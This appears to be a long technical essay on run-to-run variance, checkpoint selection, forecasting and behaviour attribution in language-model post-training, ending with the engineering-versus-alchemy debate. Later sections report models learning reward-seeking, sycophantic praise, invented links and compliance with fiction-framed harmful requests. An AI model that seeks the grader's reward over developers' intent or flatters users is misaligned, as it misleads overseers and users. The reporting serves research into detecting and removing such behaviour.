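| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

The first few extra runs bring most of the gain. Going from five runs to ten doubles the compute and adds only 0.19 points in this example.

The formula overstates the gain from choosing the best run when most of the spread comes from failed runs. The three Greek reasoning models had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so the formula predicts that the best would beat the mean by 3.7 points. The actual gap was 2.6 points, and the second-best model was only 0.2 points behind the best, so the main benefit of choosing the best run was avoiding a bad model.

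Keeping the best of several runs also favours recipes with more variable results. Suppose recipe A averages 60.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and recipe B averages 59.5 with a standard deviation of 1. A is the better choice for a team that trains one model, but a team that trains five and keeps the best can expect 60.2 from A and 60.7 from B.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, found a similar reversal when they varied hyperparameters. They tried 50 random settings for each of two classifiers that grade film reviews. Logistic regression, the simpler method, had the higher expected best score with fewer than 10 settings, but a neural network did better with more. They recommend plotting the expected best score against the number of runs, a curve that a team can estimate from runs it has already made.

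Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) prove in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is slightly too low. It is calculated as if n scores were drawn from the observed ones with replacement, so the same run can be counted twice. Averaging the best score over every group of n different runs removes the bias. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 runs, which scored 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, the expected best of two is 72.0 by the first method and 72.3 by the second.

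The uncertainty in the expected best score is harder to fix. In simulations with 50 observed scores, Tang and colleagues resampled the scores to calculate 95% confidence intervals for the expected best. For the best of 20 runs, the intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

### Why the winner's score is too high

A run can come first because it is a better model or because it got lucky on the test. If run effects and evaluation errors are independent and follow bell curves, with standard deviations σ_run and σ_eval, the winner's expected lead over the recipe mean is

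measured lead = e × √(σ²_run + σ²_eval)

true lead = measured lead × σ²_run/(σ²_run + σ²_eval)

The fraction in the second line is the share of variance in measured scores that comes from real differences between models, and on average the same share of the winner's lead is real.

With five runs and both standard deviations at 0.5 points, the winner appears to be 0.82 points above the mean but is really only 0.41 above it. Noise also makes the choice itself worse, since a perfect test would have found a model 0.58 points above the mean. Testing every model several times and averaging helps with both problems:

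| Tests per model | Measured lead | True lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Perfect test | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Sometimes almost none of the best run's lead is real. For ten-class image networks, Jordan found a measured standard deviation of 0.15 points between runs and a true one of 0.03. With those values, the best of five runs would appear to lead the average by 0.17 points but would truly lead it by about 0.007.

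A remedy that takes less compute is to retest only the winner and report only the new score. This removes the bias from randomly sampled answers, though it can't improve the choice itself. If the retest uses the same questions, the score can still be too high, because the team may have picked a model that happened to do well on those questions. To remove that bias, the team needs questions it didn't use to make the choice. Ettinger and colleagues kept four benchmarks aside for this purpose and didn't run them on the Olmo 3 base models before release.

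*ThinkBit* (2026) uses one set of questions to choose checkpoints and another to report results. To choose between compressed versions of Qwen3 models, it samples four answers to each of 313 mathematics problems that appear in neither the training prompts nor the final test. It keeps the higher-scoring checkpoint if a paired test gives p < 0.05, and otherwise keeps the smaller one. In three of seven comparisons, the difference wasn't significant, so it kept the smaller checkpoint.

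That default makes sense when one model is cheaper to run. Two seeds of the same recipe produce models that cost the same to run, so the higher scorer is still the better choice even if the difference isn't significant. But the team shouldn't claim to have shown that it is the better model.

### How Ai2 chose the Olmo 3 checkpoints

For the SFT and DPO stages of the Olmo 3 reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues used benchmark scores to pick candidates from a sweep. They then asked each candidate a series of questions and judged the answers informally, in what they call a "vibe test".

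The team had to trade off scores against answer length when choosing the direct-answer model. DPO tends to make answers longer because the preferred responses in its data are often longer. The team therefore tried several limits on the length difference between the two responses in each preference pair, took the best-scoring checkpoint for each limit, and chose among these using vibe tests and by comparing score against length. Models trained with a limit scored lower on mathematics, but the testers almost uniformly preferred their shorter answers.

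Limiting length also led to a better model after reinforcement learning, even though its scores were lower beforehand. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that, at 7 billion parameters, a more concise model makes better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed for each answer in training. The highest-scoring checkpoint at one stage may therefore be a poor starting point for the next.

They ran reinforcement learning from two DPO checkpoints, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but did better in the vibe test. They ranked the resulting checkpoints by average score and broke ties with benchmarks where longer answers have no advantage. They then ran a final vibe test to look for faults that might not have shown up in the benchmarks.

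The team tried answer limits of about 8,000 and 16,000 tokens at both model sizes, and the scores hardly changed. However, reading outputs from an internal demo revealed undesirable behavior in the 7B model with the longer limit and in the 32B model with the shorter one. The team therefore used the shorter limit for the 7B model and the longer one for the 32B model.

A vibe test still uses a small sample of answers. If a fault appears in 1% of answers, someone who reads 100 has a 37% chance of missing it. The choice also depends on the readers' tastes, so another team might prefer a different checkpoint.

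### Stopping weak runs early

A team can stop some runs early. In BERT experiments, Dodge and colleagues found that scores partway through the first pass over the training data predicted final scores well on the three smaller datasets. On the largest, scores were not good predictors until two of the three passes were complete.

They tested a simple rule, which is to start t runs, score them after a fraction f of training, and finish only the best p. In units of one full run, this costs

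tf + p(1 − f)

With enough compute for 20 full runs, the best strategy on the paraphrase task MRPC was to start 41 runs, stop 30 of them after 30% of training and finish the other 11. This takes the compute of 41 × 0.3 + 11 × 0.7 = 20 full runs. Rules of this kind gave small but fairly consistent improvements over finishing 20 runs on all four tasks.

The improvements are probably somewhat overstated, because Dodge and colleagues chose the best values of t, f and p on the same runs they used to measure the gain. Many of the BERT runs failed outright, which made them easy to spot. If a recipe rarely fails, its runs may differ too little early on for the ranking to be reliable.

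For large models, Lambert suggests watching benchmarks that post-training hardly affects, such as the knowledge test MMLU. A drop of 10 to 20 points on one of these usually means something in the setup is broken, so the team should look for a fault before trying another seed.

### Choosing a point along a run

Teams also choose among checkpoints of a single run. Dodge and colleagues found that scoring a model ten times per epoch, instead of only at the end, raised the expected best score. Part of that gain may be noise, because every extra evaluation is another chance for a lucky score. If ten checkpoints are equally good and σ_eval is 0.5 points, the highest score will be, on average, 0.77 points above the checkpoints' true performance.

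Long reinforcement learning runs can change a model much more than that, and in different directions on different benchmarks. Ai2 released the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model after 750 steps, then continued the same run to step 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1:

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Step 750 | Step 2,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
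| IFBench (precise instructions) | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval (chat quality) | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

A team that cared most about AlpacaEval would have released the model before this stage. According to Lambert, the Olmo 3 team preferred checkpoints with better mathematics, coding and reasoning scores to those with the highest chat scores from an AI judge. Ettinger and colleagues stopped the run at step 2,300 because they ran out of compute, and they note that performance was still improving.

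The safety score rose by 14.8 points between the two releases, so a safety test of the first is weak evidence about the second's safety, even though both come from the same run.

### What selection leaves to chance

Choosing the best run improves an unmeasured behaviour only if that behaviour tends to go along with the measured score. If the correlation between them across runs is ρ, the winner's expected advantage on the unmeasured behaviour is

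ρ × e standard deviations

At ρ = 0, the winner is on average no better on the other behaviour than a run picked at random. The 100 BERT models tested on HANS had a rank correlation of 0.07 between ordinary and HANS accuracy, so choosing the most accurate of them would raise expected HANS accuracy by only about 0.18 standard deviations. If ρ is negative, choosing a higher-scoring run makes the other behaviour worse on average.

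Adding the behaviour to the test suite helps, but each benchmark then has less influence on the choice. Suppose a team picks the best of five runs by the average of 12 benchmarks that vary independently and equally between seeds. The winner's expected advantage over the average run on each benchmark is 1.16/√12, or about a third of a standard deviation. For a critical behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, the team can instead discard any run below a minimum score. A noisy safety test can let a bad run through, so the chosen model needs a second test on new prompts.

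### Reporting a selected run

Someone who repeats a recipe once may not match the score of the released model, which was selected from several runs. Papers therefore need to report the average score over runs as well as the selected run's score. For the 70-billion-parameter SFT stage of Tülu 3, the average was 71.5 and the selected run scored 72.6. Lambert and colleagues listed the score for every seed, so readers can work out both.

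A paper that releases a selected run should also state:

- how many settings, seeds and checkpoints the team scored, including failed runs;
- how the team chose the winner, including any informal reading of its answers;
- whether the reported scores come from the tests used to choose it or from new ones;
- how much compute the whole search took.

*How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, likewise advises describing what didn't work along with what did. Researchers have often left out such details. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues picked 50 papers at random from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that none reported everything on their recommended list. They estimated that matching one published score would take about 18 GPU-days of searching, which the original paper hadn't mentioned.

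The number of runs matters most when a paper compares methods. If two methods are equally good and the standard deviation across runs is 0.5 points, the best of ten runs of one will beat a single run of the other by 0.77 points on average. A fair comparison uses the average over runs for both methods, or the expected best of the same number of runs.

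## What can be predicted before a run

A team can test how well it understands a recipe by writing down the expected result and a margin of error before training, then comparing them with the actual result. The margin matters because a wide forecast, such as 50 to 90 points, will nearly always be right but won't help anyone choose a recipe.

If the team has already run the recipe n times, with an average score m and a standard deviation s, a 95% interval for the next run is

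m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The multiplier t is 2.78 for five earlier runs and 4.30 for three. The 1 under the square root accounts for random variation in the next run, and the 1/n accounts for uncertainty in the average. For the SFT stage of Tülu 3, the formula predicts a score between 59.5 and 60.3 for the next 8-billion-parameter run and between about 65 and 78 for the next 70-billion-parameter run, a range too wide to be useful.

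The formula works only for a recipe that the team has already repeated. Predicting the result of training for longer or on new data requires other methods.

### Forecasting scores in reinforcement learning

Pretraining teams often fit a curve to small runs and use it to forecast the loss of a large one. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a similar curve in reinforcement learning and proposed

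R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, and R(C) is the share of held-out problems the model solves. That share starts at R₀ and approaches a ceiling of A. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the share rises.

Suppose a run starts at 30% and scores 40.3% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 45.5% after 4,000 and 50.7% after 8,000. (These numbers are invented.) Each doubling has added about 5.2 points, so a simple forecast would keep adding 5.2. The curve that passes through the same points has A = 61%, C_mid = 4,000 and B = 1, and it predicts a slowdown:

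| Forecast | At 16,000 GPU-hours | At 100,000 GPU-hours | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5.2 points per doubling | 55.8% | 69.5% | – |
| Fitted curve | 54.8% | 59.8% | 61% |
| Fitted curve if the third score were one point higher | 58.0% | 70.0% | 76% |

A one-point error in one score changes the forecast for twice the compute by about 3 points and the estimated ceiling by 15, so real fits need many accurate scores. Khatri and colleagues tested the model every 100 steps on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, sampling 16 answers to each. Sampling noise then gives each score a standard error of at most 0.4 points.

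The project used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, with most experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model. The group ignored roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run, which made the fits more stable. They fitted the curve to the next part of the run and then compared its forecast with the rest:

| Run | Data used for the fit, up to | Forecast up to |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model, repeated runs and ablations | 8,000 GPU-hours | 16,000 GPU-hours |
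| 8B model, longest run | 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours |
| Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model | 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 GPU-hours |

The later scores fell close to the curves. Each forecast used only earlier data, but it covered the rest of a run already under way. For the longest run, the team had to use half the compute before it could make the forecast.

A prediction for a new run also has to allow for variation between runs. Khatri and colleagues trained their final recipe, ScaleRL, three times and estimated an error margin of ±2 points for the ceiling. They use this margin to judge whether two recipes really differ, though it is uncertain because it comes from only three runs.

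The method works best for stable recipes. With some of the design choices the group tested, training became unstable after about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and a smooth curve fitted to the stable part of a run can't predict a later collapse. The forecasts also apply only to problems like those in the training data. In runs with small batches, scores on other benchmarks stopped improving while the score on held-out problems kept rising.

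Another approach is to forecast the weights themselves. Yuchen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that a single rank-1 component of the weight change accounts for over 99% of the gain in reasoning. That component changes roughly linearly during training, so they could estimate the final weights by extrapolating from a short early stretch.

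Yuchen and colleagues report speedups of up to 2.5 times across 13 models and 10 algorithms, with more than 96% of reasoning performance retained. Retaining 96% of a score can still lose much of the improvement from training. If training would have raised a score from 50% to 60%, 96% of the final score is 57.6%, which is about a quarter of the gain lost. The method also forecasts the end of a run from that run's beginning, so it can't predict how another seed would turn out.

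### Forecasting supervised fine-tuning

For SFT, a scaling law usually relates the loss on held-out examples to the amount of data D:

L(D) = E + k/D^β

E is the loss that more data can't remove, and k and β are constants fitted to small runs. If β is 0.5, using four times as much data halves the part of the loss above E. The law assumes that the extra examples are new. O'Neill and colleagues found that held-out loss began to rise after about two passes over the same examples.

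An accurate loss forecast can still miss a change in behaviour, because the loss averages over every token. When one of the Greek reasoning models began answering "unknown" instead of "true", only a few tokens per answer changed, but its logic score fell sharply.

### Choosing between recipes with small experiments

A team choosing between two recipes only needs to predict which will do better at full size, not the exact score of either. *DataDecide* (2025) tests how well small models can predict this for pretraining data. The project trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and tested them on 10 tasks. *Decision accuracy* is the share of dataset pairs for which the dataset that gives better results with small models also does so with the largest ones.

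With 150-million-parameter models, decision accuracy was about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so results from the small models would point to the wrong winner in about 60 of them. Many of those mistakes probably involve datasets that are almost equally good, where the wrong choice makes little difference.

Prediction accuracy also depends on the benchmark. Results from small models can predict the winner on MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions, with much less compute than on HellaSwag, which tests common sense. SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, was hard to predict at every size.

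The large models in this test have only about seven times as many parameters as the 150-million-parameter ones, so the result may not hold for larger differences in size. Chance can also reverse a ranking of datasets when the models are the same size, as it sometimes did when Chang and colleagues compared the refusal rates of one model per dataset.

Evidence is mixed on whether results from some models predict which post-training choices will work on another. O'Neill and colleagues' default LoRA learning rate carried over to a model they hadn't used to derive it, but merging midtraining runs improved Olmo 3 32B even though early tests at 7B hadn't shown a gain.

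In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the effect of one change depended on the rest of the recipe, as with ablations of data mixes. Calculating the model's final layer in 32-bit precision, which reduces the mismatch between sampler and trainer, raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early version of the recipe. In the finished ScaleRL recipe, it made little difference to the 8B model but helped the larger Scout model, so a team that tested it only on the 8B model could have dropped a useful fix.

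The compute budget can also reverse the ranking of settings. Larger batches and longer answers both slowed early progress but led to higher ceilings, so a team that stopped early would have picked the wrong settings. Comparing fitted ceilings instead of early scores reduces this risk, provided the runs last long enough to give a good fit.

### Predicting behaviour from preference data

Score forecasts don't predict whether a model will flatter users or comply with dangerous requests. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire (2026) tried to predict such changes in behavior from the preference data before running DPO. They used Ai2's Dolci data, which has about 260,000 preference pairs and was used to train Olmo 3.

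They first ran the preferred and rejected responses through a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned with SFT on Ai2's data. They identified the active features in each response with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They then combined related features into 814 clusters and sorted the response pairs into 512 groups by subject. If a concept appears more often in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, DPO should make it more common in the model's answers.

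Across concepts, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in how DPO changed the model's answers (R² = 0.9). For changes tied to a particular kind of prompt, R² was 0.58. These changes are harder to predict partly because a group of similar prompts often makes up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs.

The calculation needs no DPO run, so a team could make these predictions in advance. However, the test prompts came from Dolci, and changes on them may be easier to predict than changes on prompts that users write. The comparison also doesn't measure how much the changes would vary with another DPO seed, which is worth checking because Chen and colleagues found only partial overlap between the changes in repeated DPO runs.

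The method revealed several changes that Ai2 probably didn't intend:

- The model complied with more harmful requests, especially when the user presented them as fiction.
- It praised users for nonsensical physics theories, although its overall sycophancy hardly changed.
- It gave more links in answers about sensitive subjects, and almost all of them were invented.
- It became more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

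Few teams would think to test for the last of these. But Bhalla and colleagues chose striking examples to report, so the list doesn't show how often the method raises false alarms. A stricter test would be to list behaviours before training, including some that should stay the same, and then count the correct predictions.

### Tracing a behaviour and removing it

Ai2 says this work depended on having the individual preferred and rejected responses, the intermediate checkpoints and the full recipe. With these, the researchers could look up the examples behind a predicted change. In one pair, the prompt sets up a fictional world without ethics and asks for help finding a drug dealer. The preferred response goes along with the request and the rejected one refuses, so DPO on this pair trains the model to comply.

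Changing the data and retraining gives stronger evidence that particular examples cause a behaviour. In Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution*, OLMo 2 7B learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests that it had previously refused. A probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, identified the examples responsible. Removing them and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%. Swapping their preferred and rejected labels instead reduced it by 78%, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong.

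Bhalla and colleagues also tried correcting the training objective. One form of their correction changes the DPO loss for a pair from −log σ(βd) to

−log σ(βd + λa)

where d is again the model's shift toward the preferred response, a measures how much more that response shows the unwanted concept than the rejected one does, and λ sets the strength of the correction. At the start of training, an uncorrected pair pushes the model with a relative strength of 0.5. If λa is 2, that push falls to 0.12, so the model learns little from a pair whose preferred response shows the concept. If the rejected response shows the concept instead and λa is −2, the push rises to 0.88. With a large enough λ, training can move the model away from a concept that the data favours.

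Of several corrections tested on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, adjusting the reward in this way most consistently restored refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. It also kept much of DPO's improvement on benchmarks.

Narrower behaviours were harder to fix. The group tried to reduce four in Llama 3.1 8B: the physics flattery, the odd fan fiction, the invented links and a tendency to recognise which benchmark a question came from. The best correction lowered all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Filtering fan fiction out of the preference data only partly removed the behaviour, and the group later found a much larger set of similar examples in the SFT data.

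*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports a related problem in SFT. It trained Olmo 3 7B on a 1% sample of Ai2's reasoning data, removed the examples that seemed most responsible for a behaviour, and retrained. Many broad behaviours came back even when the model trained only on code or only on reasoning problems. Refusal was the main exception, which fits Goodfire's better results with safety. The results suggest that some behaviours come from turning a base model into an assistant rather than from a small set of examples.

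### Why some traits spread

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training data, so a team can't inspect all of it before the run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) proposes a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for working out why a trait becomes more or less common during training. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait spread.

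One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model tries to produce whatever earns a high score, even when that differs from what the developers wanted.

A simplified example shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a trick that works in only one environment earns 0.2 extra reward there, while working out what the grader rewards earns 0.1 extra in every environment. Suppose also that each update strengthens a strategy in proportion to the extra reward it earns. After 1,000 updates in one environment, the trick has received 200 units of reinforcement and the general strategy 100. If the same 1,000 updates cover ten environments equally, the trick specific to each environment receives only 20 units, while the general strategy still receives 100.

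The example assumes that a model that learns to seek reward in one environment will also do so in the others. If it has to learn this separately in each environment, the general strategy loses its advantage. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, but the rarer it is, the more varied the training has to be.

Apollo Research reports that the framework held up in tests across several reinforcement learning pipelines, which supports it as an account of how traits spread in the runs studied. To test the prediction about variety, a team would need to do several training runs at each level of variety with the same compute, and state beforehand how much reward-seeking it expects at each level.

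Evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking is mixed. In an earlier experiment, Apollo and OpenAI taught different checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 that the grader rewarded one thing and users or developers wanted another. Later checkpoints were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. The models and their training differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but a team can't assume its own recipe will show the same trend.

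Even a correct forecast of the average trend may be little help in predicting a single run. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and let it choose its own reward from 0 to 9. Zhong ran 30 seeds for each of two ways of asking for the reward. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order.

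Before training, the model always said that it was Qwen. Afterwards, some of the 60 models claimed to have human-like feelings, one kind expressed loyalty to the Party, and others produced strings of hyphenated words. An average over all 60 would describe few of them. Zhong calls this a toy project, and the recipe is unusually open to chance because nothing outside the model determines what counts as a good answer.

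## Is post-training engineering or alchemy?

Developers can forecast some results of post-training but not others, and researchers disagree about whether to call such work engineering or alchemy. The argument goes back to at least December 2017, when Ali Rahimi of Google said in a speech at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that machine learning had "become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He was accepting a prize for a paper he had written with Ben Recht.

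### The 2017 dispute

Rahimi complained that researchers didn't know why some algorithms work and others fail. François Chollet, another Google researcher, said that people in the field relied on "folklore and magic spells" (Hutson, 2018, *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?*).

In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) replied that they mainly wanted better experiments, although many listeners had taken the speech as a demand for more theory. They had meant "alchemy" as a name for a method that gets practical results, not as an insult. They objected to trying things until one worked and then offering its success as the explanation.

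One of their examples was an early case of the rounding problem behind run-to-run variance. Changing the order in which the software added numbers could lead training to a very different solution. They partly withdrew another example after a colleague traced it to an ordinary software bug. A change in rounding had turned one setting of the Adam optimizer from 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero.

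In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun of Facebook called the comparison to alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering usually comes before theory, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought that demanding theory first had done damage. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because the networks lacked mathematical guarantees, even though they worked.

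Rahimi agreed that mathematics for its own sake wouldn't help. In his *Response to Yann LeCun*, he suggested that LeCun was good at building models because he had run more experiments than almost anyone. Newcomers lack that experience, so they need simple experiments that show what each part does. The two men therefore disagreed less about theory than about how much explanation a working method needs.

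### How developers describe post-training

Developers' descriptions of post-training in 2026 support both views, sometimes in the same conversation. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers, who worked on Olmo 3, describes the recipe for DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model as an "industrial process". But he also suspects that some recipe changes are "driven by what's in fashion" rather than by careful ablations. For example, most leading developers have dropped the older kind of reinforcement learning from human feedback, but Nvidia kept a stage of it for one of its Nemotron 3 models and reported large gains.

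*Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) compares pretraining to a marathon and post-training to a hedge maze. Feuer's team at the nonprofit Open Athena made more than 100 post-trained versions of the model Snowball. The released version is the end point of a family tree of 14 models, most of which scored worse than their predecessors on at least some benchmarks.

Lambert (2026) said in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University in November, that the open research literature has "a lot of empty space" and that recipes had changed more in the past year than in the three years before it. His summary, *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, lists a principled way of running large post-training experiments among the field's neglected questions. Ettinger and colleagues swept over learning rates because the theory is less developed,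 especially for reinforcement learning.

Yet Lambert also wrote in Interconnects' *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook* that much of the industry relies on core techniques that have changed little in recent years. Both statements can be true if developers keep combining a fairly stable set of techniques in new ways.

### Five tests for engineering

"Engineering" can mean several things, and a field can have some of them without the others. Five tests separate them:

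| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Repeatable results | Does another run of the recipe give about the same result? |
| Known tolerances | How much do results vary, and how much variation is acceptable? |
| Prediction in advance | Can the team state a result and a margin of error before training? |
| Diagnosis of faults | Can the team find the cause of a failure and confirm it by removing that cause? |
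| Transfer to new cases | Does the recipe work with another base model, dataset or size? |

The tests don't require a complete theory. Watt's steam engines could have passed most of them before anyone understood thermodynamics. But theory makes some of the tests easier to pass, especially prediction and transfer, because engineers can use it to work out which differences between two cases matter.

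### Factories have scatter too

Run-to-run variance alone doesn't make post-training alchemy, since no factory makes two identical parts. Suppose a factory makes metal shafts that must be within 0.05 mm of 20 mm. If the diameters follow a bell curve centred on 20 mm with a standard deviation of 0.02 mm, about 1.2% of the shafts will be out of tolerance. The factory can measure every shaft and throw away the unusable ones without knowing why any two differ. If it halves the standard deviation, fewer than one shaft in a million will be out of tolerance.

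Post-training teams use similar controls when they train several models and choose one, or average their weights, but they usually don't state a tolerance. The three 70-billion-parameter SFT runs in Tülu 3 had a standard deviation of 1.33 points. If a buyer required a score within one point of the recipe's average, about 45% of runs would fail, although an estimate from three runs is very rough.

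A language model is also much harder to inspect than a shaft. A gauge measures the diameter that matters, but no test covers every prompt a user might write. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 3,000 test prompts. The 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is then about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so the model could still give 1,000 harmful answers to a million similar requests a day. This bound holds only if users' requests resemble the test prompts, and people who write jailbreaks look for prompts that the tests missed.

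### The case for engineering

Average benchmark scores often vary little between repeated runs. Across five SFT runs of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, the average score had a standard deviation of 0.13 points, small enough for useful comparisons between recipes.

Teams also reuse whole pipelines. Ai2 released Tülu 3 in November 2024 and OLMo 2, which uses a different base model, a month later. Lambert told Timbers how Ai2 got from one to the other: "We just applied the recipe." Ettinger and colleagues developed the Olmo 3 recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model. Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days from the start of that model's training to its final evaluation.

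The best evidence for engineering is that researchers have traced serious faults to specific causes. Many BERT runs failed because the training code left out a correction in the optimizer, and restoring it prevented most of the failures. Thinking Machines Lab stopped a reinforcement learning run from collapsing by making the sampler and trainer agree exactly. In both cases, researchers tested a suspected cause by changing it, the kind of controlled experiment Rahimi and Recht asked for.

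A sceptic can reply that much of the knowledge needed to apply a recipe isn't written down. Walsh and colleagues had to search again for learning rates when they adapted the Tülu 3 recipe. Lambert says companies and nonprofits ask him for post-training advice, but that he would need to spend about twenty hours a week on a recipe's details before he could give any. He also says a recipe is fairly stable once a team has it working but hard to rebuild from scratch. Timbers has seen several recipes collapse after a team changed too many things at once.

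This reply weakens the claim that recipes transfer easily, but the diagnoses still hold, because a missing correction in the optimizer is a fault no matter how experienced the team is.

### The case for alchemy

Developers find many settings by trial and error and can't always explain why the best ones work better. Interconnects gives an example from the reports on two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. Both reports recommend changing the sampling temperature during reinforcement learning, but according to Timbers, one recommends starting high and going low, and the other recommends the opposite.

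Some results also contradict common sense. learnycurve, describing work on Olmo 3, reports that removing incorrect programs from a reasoning model's training data can often make the model worse. The post suggests that varied reasoning matters more than correct answers, but it also offers a second explanation. An explanation that comes only after the result, when a different one would fit equally well, does little to help predict the next result.

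A similar puzzle arises in multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a newer technique in which a team trains separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and programming. A general model then writes answers, and the relevant specialist guides it token by token. Lambert and Timbers discuss an Nvidia report in which specialists trained with substantially different pipelines couldn't be combined well this way. Nvidia's researchers suspect that the specialists and the general model had learned different styles of reasoning, so the specialists were scoring answers unlike any they would have written. This can be tested, and Lambert wants Nvidia to release the specialists so others can study it.

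Many papers also compare one run of a new method with one run of an old one, so some of their recommendations may be based on lucky random seeds.

LeCun would answer that trial and error is normal when practice is ahead of theory. The opposite temperature schedules could both be right, because the best value of one setting often depends on the others. Relying on single-run comparisons is a fault in how researchers work rather than a fact about post-training, since teams could stop now by training more models. But Rahimi's complaint was about how researchers work. Until someone tests both temperature schedules with several seeds on each model, nobody can tell whether they suit different recipes or neither has any effect.

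Unplanned behaviour is the harder problem for the engineering side. For example, a Llama model learned from Ai2's preference data to give invented links. A team that tunes its recipe on benchmark scores has no reason to notice this. The engineering side can reply that Goodfire's researchers identified the change from the preference data, without running DPO first. Other teams could check for unplanned behaviour this way, though few do yet.

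### Skills, habits and values

People who call post-training engineering and people who call it alchemy often have different training results in mind. Post-training is most like engineering when the aim is a benchmark score, and least like it when the aim is values that hold in new situations.

| Test | Benchmark skill | Habits such as format and language | Values and refusals in new situations |
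|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable results | Usually, with some bad runs | For strong effects | Fairly good with one base model |
| Known tolerances | Sometimes | Rarely | Very rarely |
| Prediction in advance | Over short ranges | Often the direction | Some broad changes |
| Diagnosis of faults | Often | Often | Partial |
| Transfer to new cases | Methods more than settings | Little evidence | Poor across base models |

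Some teams now publish margins of error for *benchmark skill*. Feuer reports an average rank (lower is better) of 8.13 for Snowball and 8.93 for OpenAI's gpt-oss across a set of benchmarks. Two models would have to differ by 4.14 for the gap to be significant, so this comparison doesn't show which is better. The margin lets readers judge the claim, but it describes finished models, not repeated runs.

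Forecasts of skill are useful but depend on the curve used to make them. Khatri and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve because it fitted their runs more reliably than the power law common in pretraining, not because a theory predicted it. Engineers use many formulas for the same reason, but such formulas are safest within the range already tested. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to its reinforcement learning runs, one that rises steadily with each doubling of compute and one that levels off. Both matched the data well, so the data couldn't show which would hold with more compute. For MATH-500, the levelling curve gave an estimated ceiling of 90.4% for a run on mathematics and code. The estimate for a run on mathematics alone was 100%, but only because the fit allowed nothing higher. The paper warns against reading either number as a real limit.

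*Habits* recur across models when training strongly favors them. All three Greek reasoning models reasoned in Greek, but they differed widely in how often they omitted the requested final line. Habits are also fairly easy to predict from the training examples, as Goodfire's work on preference data showed.

Refusals are more repeatable than many people might expect, provided the base model stays the same. Models from one pretraining run refuse nearly the same prompts, whatever the post-training seed. Refusals transfer much less reliably, because a new base model may refuse different requests after identical post-training. Diagnosis is also incomplete, since removing the examples that Goodfire blamed for harmful compliance only partly eliminated the behaviour.

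There is even less evidence about broader values, such as whether a model stays honest when a lie would earn a higher reward. Lambert lists character training and its effect on safety among the questions researchers have neglected.

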